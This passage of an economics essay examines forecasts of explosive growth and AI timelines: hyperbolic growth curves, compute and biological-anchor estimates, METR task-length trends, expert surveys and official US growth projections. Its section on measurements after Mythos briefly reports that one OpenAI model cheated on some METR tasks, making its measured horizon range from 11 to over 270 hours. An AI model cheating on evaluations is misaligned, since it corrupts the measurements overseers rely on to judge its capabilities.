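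The physicist Yakovenko looks at when the hyperbolic pattern began as well as when it ended. He plots one divided by population, which under hyperbolic growth with *B* = 1 falls in a straight line to zero at the singularity. In his data, population grew roughly exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BC, doubling about every 1,900 years, and then accelerated slowly. The plot follows a steep straight line only from about 1700 to 2000, and that line would reach zero in 2030. He attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and he finds that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to population over those three centuries. Von Foerster had therefore treated a pattern that held for about 300 years as if it had held for 2,000.

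Yakovenko attributes the end of the pattern to the length of a human life. On a hyperbolic curve with *B* = 1, the time population would take to double if it kept adding the same number of people each year equals the number of years left before the singularity. That was 300 years in 1730 and would be 30 years in 2000. He argues that a population can't keep reorganising itself on a timescale shorter than its members' lives. This is an analogy with physics, and it explains less about the fall in births than Galor's account does. It also wouldn't limit output, since factories and software can multiply faster than people grow up.

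Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a population peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. There are good reasons to doubt his forecast. The formula he chose to avoid infinity has its maximum at the old singularity date by construction. It also puts the fastest growth in the late 1990s, at under 2% a year, but growth actually peaked thirty years earlier, at 2.1%. The world had 8.06 billion people in 2023, and growth near 1% a year would take it past his maximum by 2026.

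### Growth in steps

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats the same history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each far faster than the last. He used the economist Brad De Long's estimates of world output over two million years, with his own revisions. His preferred model in the paper's May 2000 version has three such periods.

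| Mode of growth | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The last row looks strange because the world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In his model, one growth mode can blend gradually into the next, and he thought the world was still halfway through a slow change from farming to industry. If so, growth should have been rising towards 12% a year. But by Roodman's figures, world output took 19 years to double after 2000, which is evidence against this version of the model.

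Hanson then asked what would happen if history repeated itself. Each new mode had cut the doubling time by a factor of about 150 to 240. If the next mode cut the 6.3-year doubling time by the same factors, the economy would double every one to two weeks. To estimate when that mode would begin, he assumed that each mode lasts until output has multiplied by about as much as it did in an earlier one. His preferred model put the end of the industrial mode in 1976 or 1996, both already past. A simpler model, the sum of four exponential curves, gave 1963, 2032 or 2066, with a new doubling time of between under three weeks and four years.

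Hanson's estimates changed considerably between versions of his paper. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he suggested that a new growth mode might begin within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The May 2000 version gave a doubling time of weeks and a start within a century. In the December version, Hanson (2000) gave a doubling time of days and said that the evidence suggested this only "weakly". Little history had been added in those two and a half years, but with only two or three past transitions to learn from, small changes in how the modeller joins the curves produce very different forecasts.

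Hanson also fitted a single hyperbolic curve to the data. It reached infinity in 2004, and its average error was 10%, compared with less than 2% for the models with separate modes.

### Roodman's 2047

Roodman's model is the most careful attempt to get a date from a smooth curve. His preferred data begin in 10,000 BC, with four million people each living on $400 a year (in 1990 dollars), for a world output of $1.6 billion. They end in 2019, with an output of $73.6 trillion. He prefers output to population because he thinks it better indicates a society's capacity to innovate.

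Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth line and treated each point's distance from it as error. But a plague or a lucky invention changes the economy's size, which changes how fast it grows afterwards. Roodman's equation accounts for this by making growth at every moment the sum of a feedback term (*sY*^*B*, as above), a small constant loss or gain, and a random shock. He then chose the values that made each observation as likely as possible given the one before. He estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

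Roodman used the fitted equation to generate 10,000 alternative histories from 10,000 BC, with slightly different parameters each time. In a smaller batch of twenty, one economy exploded, meaning its output became infinite, by 3000 BC, and others hadn't done so by AD 5000. The median year of explosion was 1527. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths, which is a good fit. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable. Starting from output in 2019, however, the chance that a path never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, and the median explosion comes in 2047. Growth on the curve would pass 30% a year around 2040.

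The margin of 16 years either way is a 95% confidence interval for the *median* explosion year. It measures how precisely 36 data points determine that median, and individual paths in the model can explode well before or after it. Every path obeys the same equation, with only its four parameters and random variation allowed to differ, so the interval leaves out doubt about the curve's form, such as the possibility that output stopped following the equation in 1970. Von Foerster's margin of five and a half years had the same limitation. If a reader gives Roodman's equation a one-in-five chance of still describing the world, it contributes about 10 percentage points to her probability of an explosion by 2047, rather than 50.

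To test the equation, Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, simulated paths forward to 1820, and found that the real figure for 1820 fell at the 95th percentile of those paths. He ran this test for 14 dates in all. If the equation were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each would be independent of the others. Instead, 1820, 1870 and 1913 all came in above the 90th percentile, which should happen at three given dates about once in a thousand tries. The four most recent results, all since 1990, were low. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history implies.

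The recent shortfall has a large effect on the date. By the formula for time left, a *B* of 0.55 and an explosion 28 years after 2019 imply that the world economy was already growing at about 6.5% a year, when the actual rate was about 3.7%. The equation uses only the economy's size, not its recent growth rate. Keeping Roodman's *B* but starting from the observed growth rate gives about 50 years, or the late 2060s, and starting from 3% gives 61 years, or about 2080. These calculations leave out the random shocks. So even a reader who believes in hyperbolic growth has reason to put the date decades after 2047, and to wonder whether the world economy is repeating what population did after 1968, when its growth rate moved away from the curve while its level stayed near it.

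### The data and the single history behind the curves

The ancient figures are partly guesses. Published estimates of past population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because researchers copied one another's figures. Roodman scaled the early figures down and then up by an uncertainty factor that reaches about 2.7 for the oldest data, which moved the median year only to 2050 and 2043 respectively. The choice of sample matters more. With data going back a million years, including every year since 1950 gives 2060, while including only one figure per decade after 1950 gives 2041.

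These checks change the numbers but keep Roodman's method of filling the gaps between them. He had very few estimates of income per person before 1500, so he assumed that income rose and fell with population. In his series, average world income falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, though historians think that the Black Death made the surviving Europeans richer. Using De Long's series instead lowers *B* from 0.60 to 0.52 when both series stop in 2000. The ancient data seem good enough to show that growth accelerated over thousands of years, since no plausible error could turn a doubling time of a millennium into one of twenty years, but they can't show whether it accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps.

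Even perfect data would cover only one world history. Roodman considered treating continents as separate experiments before 1500, but the series for the Americas is too short, and Eurasia so dominates the world total that studying it alone adds little. With only one history, very different curves can fit about equally well. Yakovenko reports that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette got decent fits to population up to 2000 with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 by adjusting the exponent each time. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

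Some economists think that modern growth is slower than exponential. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that TFP rises by roughly equal amounts each year rather than equal percentages, so its growth rate gradually falls. They also find that this pattern gives useful long-term forecasts, while an exponential doesn't. However, Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that the yearly increment itself jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930. A reader can therefore accept slow, additive growth in ordinary times and still expect occasional jumps, though the additive model doesn't predict when the next one will happen.

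### Whether AI could restore the feedback

The fall in birth rates is the most serious problem for these curves, because it broke a known link in the process that produced the acceleration. Extra output used to support more people, and therefore more inventors, but now it mostly raises incomes. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that this cancelled the singularity, since a richer world no longer produces researchers in proportion to its wealth. Roodman's equation can't reflect the change, because it treats a dollar of output the same whether it comes from more people or from richer ones.

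Roodman replies in part that rich societies can still pay for more research without having more children, so the feedback from output to technology doesn't depend on births alone. With that feedback, growth in his theoretical model almost always speeds up or decays instead of settling at a steady positive rate. He therefore thinks the steady growth of the past two centuries needs explaining more than the long acceleration does. In the United States, income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth has fallen to a quarter of its former rate. Economists have no equally simple theory of why growth has been so constant. Roodman adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, though he doesn't claim to know that the current one will.

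He reads the infinity as a sign of instability. In one simulation, he adds natural resources that the economy uses up as it grows. Output takes off as before, then collapses as the resources run out. The history before the take-off looks much the same with or without the resource limit, so a good fit to the past doesn't show whether a collapse will follow. The curve is easier to defend as evidence of instability than as a source of dates. It supports giving some probability to growth far outside the range of the past century, in either direction, and makes a forecast of permanent 2% growth look less like a neutral default.

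AI could turn money into researchers directly, because a company could run artificial scientists on rented computers instead of waiting for more people to grow up and study. Alexander suggests that this could revive hyperbolic growth, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible channel for another economic explosion. If so, the feedback from output to researchers would return, possibly in a much faster form, provided that the extra research raises output enough to pay for still more research. But this argument also weakens the case for 2047, because the timing would depend on when AI can do the work of researchers, and twelve thousand years of population and output estimates contain no information about that.

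## Dates derived from computing trends, AI task lengths and expert surveys

To estimate when machines will match people at research, or at work in general, forecasters usually look for something about computers that has grown steadily. They choose a level of it that they take to equal human ability, and extend the trend until it gets there. If the quantity doubles at regular intervals, the calculation is short:

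years left = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present level)

Setting the threshold ten times too high adds 3.3 doublings, or 3.3 years if the quantity doubles every year, however far away the threshold is. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally. If the threshold is a thousand times the present level, it is about ten doublings away, which takes ten years if the quantity doubles every year and twenty if it doubles every two years. For distant thresholds, the growth rate therefore matters more than the exact threshold. This assumes that some level of the measured quantity amounts to human ability, which is the weakest assumption behind most of these dates.

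### Kurzweil's computation per dollar

Kurzweil tracked how many calculations per second $1,000 buys. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that matching a human brain would take about 10^16 calculations per second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2020. He allowed most of another decade for the software, which he thought engineers would develop largely by scanning brains and learning how they work. He therefore predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test in 2029, conversing so well that judges couldn't tell it from a person.

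Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity uses the same trend with a much higher threshold. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing, each year's new machines would add 10^35 calculations per second. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 each total 10^26, so one year's new machines would have a billion times the computing power of all those brains. Kurzweil called this the singularity, but the trend gives no reason to set the threshold at a billion. He expected each year's new machines to roughly equal all living human brains by the early 2030s, but decided that this wouldn't be a profound enough change to count. Someone who disagrees could use the same trend to date the singularity more than ten years earlier.

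Going from 10^16 in 2020 to 10^26 in 2045 takes 33 doublings, or one every nine months. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil used a figure of about 10^14 calculations per second for the brain, a hundredth of his earlier figure. The difference of 6.6 doublings brings the hardware date forward by five years at nine months a doubling, or by thirteen years at two years a doubling. He kept both 2029 and 2045. Keeping 2029 is defensible because he had always expected the software to arrive after the hardware, but the date then depends on his judgement of how long the software would take, which can't be derived from the price of computing.

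### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the total computation needed to train an AI system that could transform the economy. Training is the stage at which a system learns from data. Her method is called "biological anchors" because it bases the estimate on comparisons with living things.

One of her anchors is the learning in a human lifetime. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, thirty years of learning, or about 10^9 seconds, take 10^24 operations. The anchor at the other extreme is evolution, based on the roughly 10^41 operations performed by the nervous systems of all the animals that lived before people evolved. Between these she placed several estimates for artificial neural networks of roughly brain-like size, and one based on the amount of information in the human genome. She weighted the anchors and gave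 most of the weight to the neural networks.

Cotra then estimated when a company could afford that much computation. She assumed that its price would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that spending would rise until the size of the economy limited it. Her median was around 2050. Under these assumptions, while spending doubles every two years, the effective computation a company can afford doubles about every nine months and grows tenfold in about two and a half years. The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so on the same trend they would be reached more than forty years apart. The median therefore depends heavily on how she weighted the anchors, and different weights would have been reasonable.

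Cotra has since moved her dates earlier. In 2022 she put her median at about 2040, partly because she had lowered the threshold to AI that can automate AI research. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research and development, without needing people, by the end of that year. Some forecasters thought this a bit high, but a month later she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that it once more seemed about right to her. She now works at METR, and her evidence in that post is the length of tasks AI can do, with no mention of brains.

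### How METR measures task length

Forecasters now mostly extrapolate from AI's time horizon instead of computation. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's time horizon measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success:

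P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the formula gives one half. The horizon measures difficulty by the time people need, and AI models usually finish the tasks several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns against assuming that a model has a 50% chance of success on each task of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

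METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months over six years. A straight line fitted to the plot explained 98% of the variation, according to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which disputes that the growth is exponential.

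More recent estimates show faster growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, gave a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure, while the trend since 2019 gives 196 days. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old set, so changing the tasks and testing software had a considerable effect by itself. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

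### From 16 hours to a working year

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Suppose AI matches people once it can do a task that takes a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 125 times as long as 16 hours, or about seven doublings. The table shows how many years after March 2026 AI would reach that level for different starting points and doubling times.

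| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | 89 days each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 hours (top of the interval) | 5.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 16 hours | 7.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 8.5 hours (bottom of the interval) | 7.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 4 hours (80% success) | 9.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 5.2 |

A starting point of 16 hours gives dates of late 2027, mid-2028 and spring 2030. The choice of doubling time moves the date by more than two years. Uncertainty about Mythos moves it by eight months at the fastest rate and nineteen months at the slowest.

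The last row uses a figure of 4 hours for Mythos at 80% success, from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by two doublings, or six to fourteen months. If the true figure is nearer 3 hours, that adds another 0.4 of a doubling. This delay is modest, but 80% is still a low standard for most work. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the graph does not address reliability at all, and that there are no data for 95% or 99% success.

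METR's formula can be used to estimate roughly how much longer it would take to meet a higher reliability standard. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, then *β* is 1 and the 99% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 99, or about ten minutes for Mythos. Getting from there to 2,000 hours takes 13.6 doublings, nearly twice as many as from 16 hours. That would take 3.3 years if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and 7.9 years if it doubles every seven months. This calculation extrapolates the fitted curve far beyond what METR has tested. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but says that measuring the 99% horizon accurately would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

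### Measurements after Mythos

By mid-2026, METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models. Only 5 of the 228 take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. The lowest and highest are 4.6 doublings apart, so the scoring rule alone would move the date when the horizon reaches a working year by more than a year, even at the fastest doubling rate.

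In November METR published a new set of results on much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Going from 40 hours to a working year takes 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is 20 months from September 2026, or May 2028, close to the date for Mythos at four months a doubling. However, most of the human times in the new set are estimates rather than timed attempts.

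Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people have a fairly small effect on the projected date. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by about five months if each doubling takes four months. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but he didn't have the data to test this.

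It is harder to know whether the doubling time will stay the same. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once AI companies were spending a sizeable share of their computing on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks that a program scores. The November figures show no slowdown yet. METR rejects a levelling-off curve because it has seen no sign of one, but it points out that the early part of such a curve looks exponential. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence about when the growth will end.

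The AI Futures Project allows for the possibility that task length grows hyperbolically, with each doubling taking less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28, and task length becomes infinite after 40 months, in the summer of 2029. METR found that a hyperbolic curve fitted worse than an exponential for models up to March 2025. Later evidence could favour the hyperbolic curve if AI speeds up its own development, as METR suspects is already happening at Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, included this kind of growth in his forecast. His median date for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing *AI 2027*, and 2028 by the time it was published in 2025.

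### Whether a year-long task is the right threshold

No measurement shows that handling tasks of 2,000 hours, or one working year, equals human ability. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to task lengths of a working day, week, month and year, and describes the results as extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace software products. Using a month (167 hours) as the threshold instead of a year removes 3.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by ten months at the fastest rate above and by two years at the slowest.

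Cotra gives a good reason to think that a threshold of year-long tasks is too high. A one-hour task, such as finding a bug, is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a year-long project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them could manage projects of any size by handing out the pieces. The threshold would then be only one doubling beyond GPT-6 Astra's task length of a working week. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But if she is even partly right, the trend could pass the threshold well before it reaches 2,000 hours.

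Other evidence suggests that the threshold is too low. METR's times are for a skilled person new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who knows the code could often finish sooner. The tasks are also self-contained, and a program can check the answers. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and its November tests included some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations in one of these tests, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas all models a year earlier were clearly below it. There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

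Records of AI use inside companies give a much shorter horizon than METR's benchmark. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for faulty tools and for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates extrapolated from the benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If the gap stayed constant at 33-fold, closing it would take about five more doublings, which would delay the date by about fifteen months if each doubling takes 89 days, or almost three years if each takes seven months. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam argues, task lengths are doubling more slowly in real work than on the benchmark, and the delay could be much longer.

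OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length they could manage at this fairly low success rate more than doubled in seven months. These figures therefore don't show that progress on real work has stalled. Naam's slower growth is for 80% success from June to October, so both findings could hold. The mix of tasks that researchers give to agents may also have changed.

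The agents' success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

### Dates from surveys

Surveys ask people for a date rather than extending a trend. The research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and reports 2,778 respondents for 2023. Respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast in 2023 gave this a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in 2022, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In a later round, the date was 2042.

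AI Impacts also asked about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. A prediction-market question, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, lists the answers from the first three surveys. For the 2023 survey, the table uses VentureBeat's figure of 2047, while the market page gives 2048.

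| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. Different respondents answered the two questions, so few of them had a chance to notice the conflict. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered several particular jobs, which may have reminded them how hard some jobs are to automate. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Whatever the reason, asking about occupations instead of tasks made the date about seven decades later. The forecast for tasks moved by only thirteen years after a year of rapid progress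 in AI.

The form of the question has a smaller effect. AI Impacts asked some people for the probability that a milestone would be feasible by a given year, and others for the year by which it would reach a given probability. Answers about fixed years tend to imply later dates. The researchers then have to fit a full probability distribution to each person's few answers and combine the distributions. Both steps involve judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*), so an AI Impacts date depends partly on the analysis.

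The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a median of 2050 for AGI. The definition is demanding: AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reports that experts gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree by then that AGI exists. Multiplying 80% by one half gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, so the unconditional median must be later. (This is approximate, since both figures are medians.)

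In the panel's first report, the 23% figure for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 was the experts' forecast of the share of panel members who would choose that scenario in 2030. The report appeared to present it as the probability of the scenario, and the institute corrected the report after a reader pointed this out, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The two can differ, because an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the scenario, and that the other 77% will be right, would give the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will choose it.

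Forecasters on Metaculus give earlier dates than either survey. In July 2026 their median was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second definition is stricter and includes physical skill, such as assembling a model car from instructions. Both questions draw on forecasters from the same site, so the four-year gap comes from the definitions. The dates from Metaculus, the panel and AI Impacts range from 2028 to 2116, but each question describes a slightly different machine, so the range doesn't measure how far the groups disagree.

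### Cost, adoption and output

A time horizon doesn't include the price of the AI's work. METR has therefore proposed an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which a person and an AI get the same improvement for the same money. The AI is the better value only below that budget. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. The expenditure horizons of six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best model gained about 1.5%, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. These estimates are very uncertain and newer models may do better, but they show that an AI can be capable of a task and still cost more than a person once the easy improvements run out.

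The AI Impacts definitions do include cost, since the machines must work more cheaply than people, but they leave out adoption and output.

In the earlier illustrative forecast, a 70% chance that AI could do month-long office projects by 2035 led to a 5.6% chance of explosive growth by 2045. If the forecaster raises the 70% to 95% because of METR's trend and leaves the probabilities of the other stages unchanged, the chance of explosive growth rises only to 7.6%. She might reasonably raise the other probabilities too, because AI that arrives in 2028 has more time to spread by 2042 than AI that arrives in 2035. But she would need evidence about prices, firms and production to decide by how much.

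## How official growth projections and estimates of AI's effect are built

Official forecasters work out how many people will have jobs, how much capital they will use, and how productive the two will be together. They combine these with the growth-accounting identity:

output growth = TFP growth + (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth)

The shares are the portions of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers. In a competitive economy, they also measure how strongly output responds to each input. With the conventional American shares of one third for capital and two thirds for labour, 1% more capital raises output by about 0.33%, and 1% more labour raises it by about 0.67%. The identity always balances because TFP is defined as the growth that capital and labour don't account for.

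### The CBO baseline

CBO uses two models to project output (Betz, 2025, *CBO's Economic Forecast*). A Solow-type growth model projects potential output, the most the economy can sustainably produce, from the potential labour force, the capital stock and TFP. A second model projects how actual output will move around that potential as spending, prices and interest rates change. Over a decade, potential output matters most. For instance, when CBO estimated the effects of the 2025 tax and spending law on output, it used only a short-term model for 2025 and 2026. It then reduced that model's weight to 75%, 50% and 25% over the next three years and gave the rest to a growth model (CBO, 2026, working paper).

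CBO projects that potential output will grow by 2.1% a year until 2030 and by 1.8% a year from 2031 to 2036. American Action Forum's *Productivity and Politics* attributes 1.4% of the 1.8% to output per worker, which leaves 0.4% for the number of workers, and gives TFP growth as 1.1%. The table puts these figures into the identity, with capital growth calculated as the amount needed to match the total.

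| Component | Growth per year | Share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 1.1% | – | 1.1 points |
| Labour | 0.4% | 2/3 | 0.27 points |
| Capital | 1.3% (implied) | 1/3 | 0.43 points |
| Output | | | 1.8% |

This is approximate, since CBO's shares may differ and it forecasts TFP for the nonfarm business sector, which produces about three-quarters of GDP. If the 1.1% applies only to that sector, TFP contributes closer to 0.8 points and capital must contribute more. Either way, TFP is the largest component and labour adds very little. CBO now expects 2.4 million fewer working-age Americans in 2035 than it did a year earlier, largely because of lower immigration (Bove, 2026, *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*).

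CBO adds 0.1 percentage point a year to growth for AI, which makes output 1% higher in 2036, according to Axios' *Deficits to stay high, fiscal trajectory "not sustainable"*. CBO expects productivity to improve as more businesses adopt generative AI, partly offsetting the slower growth of the labour force. This adjustment is large by CBO's standards. By comparison, Betz's slides estimate that an extra $500 billion of federal infrastructure spending, paid for by cutting other spending, would raise GDP by 0.12% in 2034.

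CBO reposted its February 2026 report with corrections in March. In June, *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller, 2026) still cited growth of 1.8% and an AI effect of 0.1 points, which it described as an addition to TFP growth.

AI also affects GDP through investment. White House economists estimated that AI-related investment added 1.3 percentage points to annualised growth in the first half of 2025, according to Anews' *Artificial intelligence could lift GDP between 1% to 45%* (2026). A new data centre counts as output when a company builds it, even if its AI never makes anyone more productive, so an investment boom can raise growth for a few years without any change in TFP.

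### The administration's 3%

The White House expects growth of 3.0% a year over the eleven-year budget period (Deseret News, 2026). It expects the labour force to barely grow and productivity to rise 2.9% a year, about twice the rate CBO projects. After ten years, the economy would be about 12% larger under the White House's forecast than under CBO's.

The administration gives no figure for TFP growth, but the identity implies a range. If labour doesn't grow and capital grows at the 1.3% in the table, TFP would have to grow by about 2.6% a year. If capital instead grew as fast as output, at 3%, TFP would still have to grow by 2%. American Action Forum points out that labour productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since 1948, and has never sustained growth of 3% or more for longer than twelve months. The administration's GDP path is above the highest forecast in the Wall Street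 Journal's April survey, according to Econbrowser's *What Drives the Administration's Trend GDP Forecast?* (2026).

Recent productivity growth gives the administration some support. Labour productivity has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, up from 1.3% between 2013 and 2019, according to Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a summary of a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. The study attributes the increase to firms shedding workers they had kept during the pandemic, and finds no significant link with six measures of AI use across industries. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the increase probably has causes older than generative AI. If this is right, it would be a mistake to cite AI as the reason to project the faster growth forward for ten years, although AI could still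 raise productivity later.

### Why the baseline has no break in it

CBO bases its long-run forecast of TFP on a weighted average of the past 25 years' growth. Suppose TFP growth jumped from 1.1% to 5%. With equal weights, one such year would raise the average by 3.9/25, or 0.16 percentage points, and three would raise it by less than half a point. Heavier weights on recent years would make the average respond faster, but it still wouldn't reflect the jump until after it had begun.

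CBO's staff can adjust the average for changes unlike anything in the past 25 years, and the 0.1 points for AI looks like such an adjustment. They could make a much larger one, so the size of the AI effect depends on their judgement rather than the mathematics. But even a large adjustment would only move the economy to a higher steady growth rate, because a Solow-type model has no feedback from output to research.

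CBO assumes that current laws stay unchanged, which allows for rapid technical progress but excludes new laws that would speed AI up, restrict it or redistribute its gains. It projects that wages and salaries will be 42.0% of GDP in 2026 and average 42.1% from 2031 to 2036, while corporate profits fall from 11.1% to 10.0%. If machines took over a large share of work, we would expect income to move from wages to profits instead.

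CBO (2026) places its central path in the middle of the likely outcomes, so a small chance of explosive growth would barely move it. Suppose CBO's staff gave explosive growth a 10% chance. The median of the whole distribution would then be at about the 56th percentile of the ordinary outcomes. CBO's two-thirds range for average nominal growth to 2036 implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If real growth is about as uncertain, the 56th percentile is less than 0.2 points above their median. The published forecast would rise from 1.8% to about 2%, and readers could not tell from that figure that CBO's staff took explosive growth seriously.

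### Acemoglu's 0.66%

To estimate AI's effect on TFP, economists often start from Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. In an efficient economy, if one activity becomes slightly more productive, TFP rises by that improvement multiplied by the activity's share of the economy. If bookkeeping accounts for 2% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%. For AI, the formula becomes

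TFP gain = share of output affected × average cost saving

Daron Acemoglu used this formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He needed three estimates from other researchers:

- **Exposure.** About 19.9% of work, weighted by wages, consists of tasks that AI could speed up substantially. This comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues.
- **Profitability.** Firms will find it worthwhile to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years. Multiplying 19.9% by 23% gives 4.6% of output affected.
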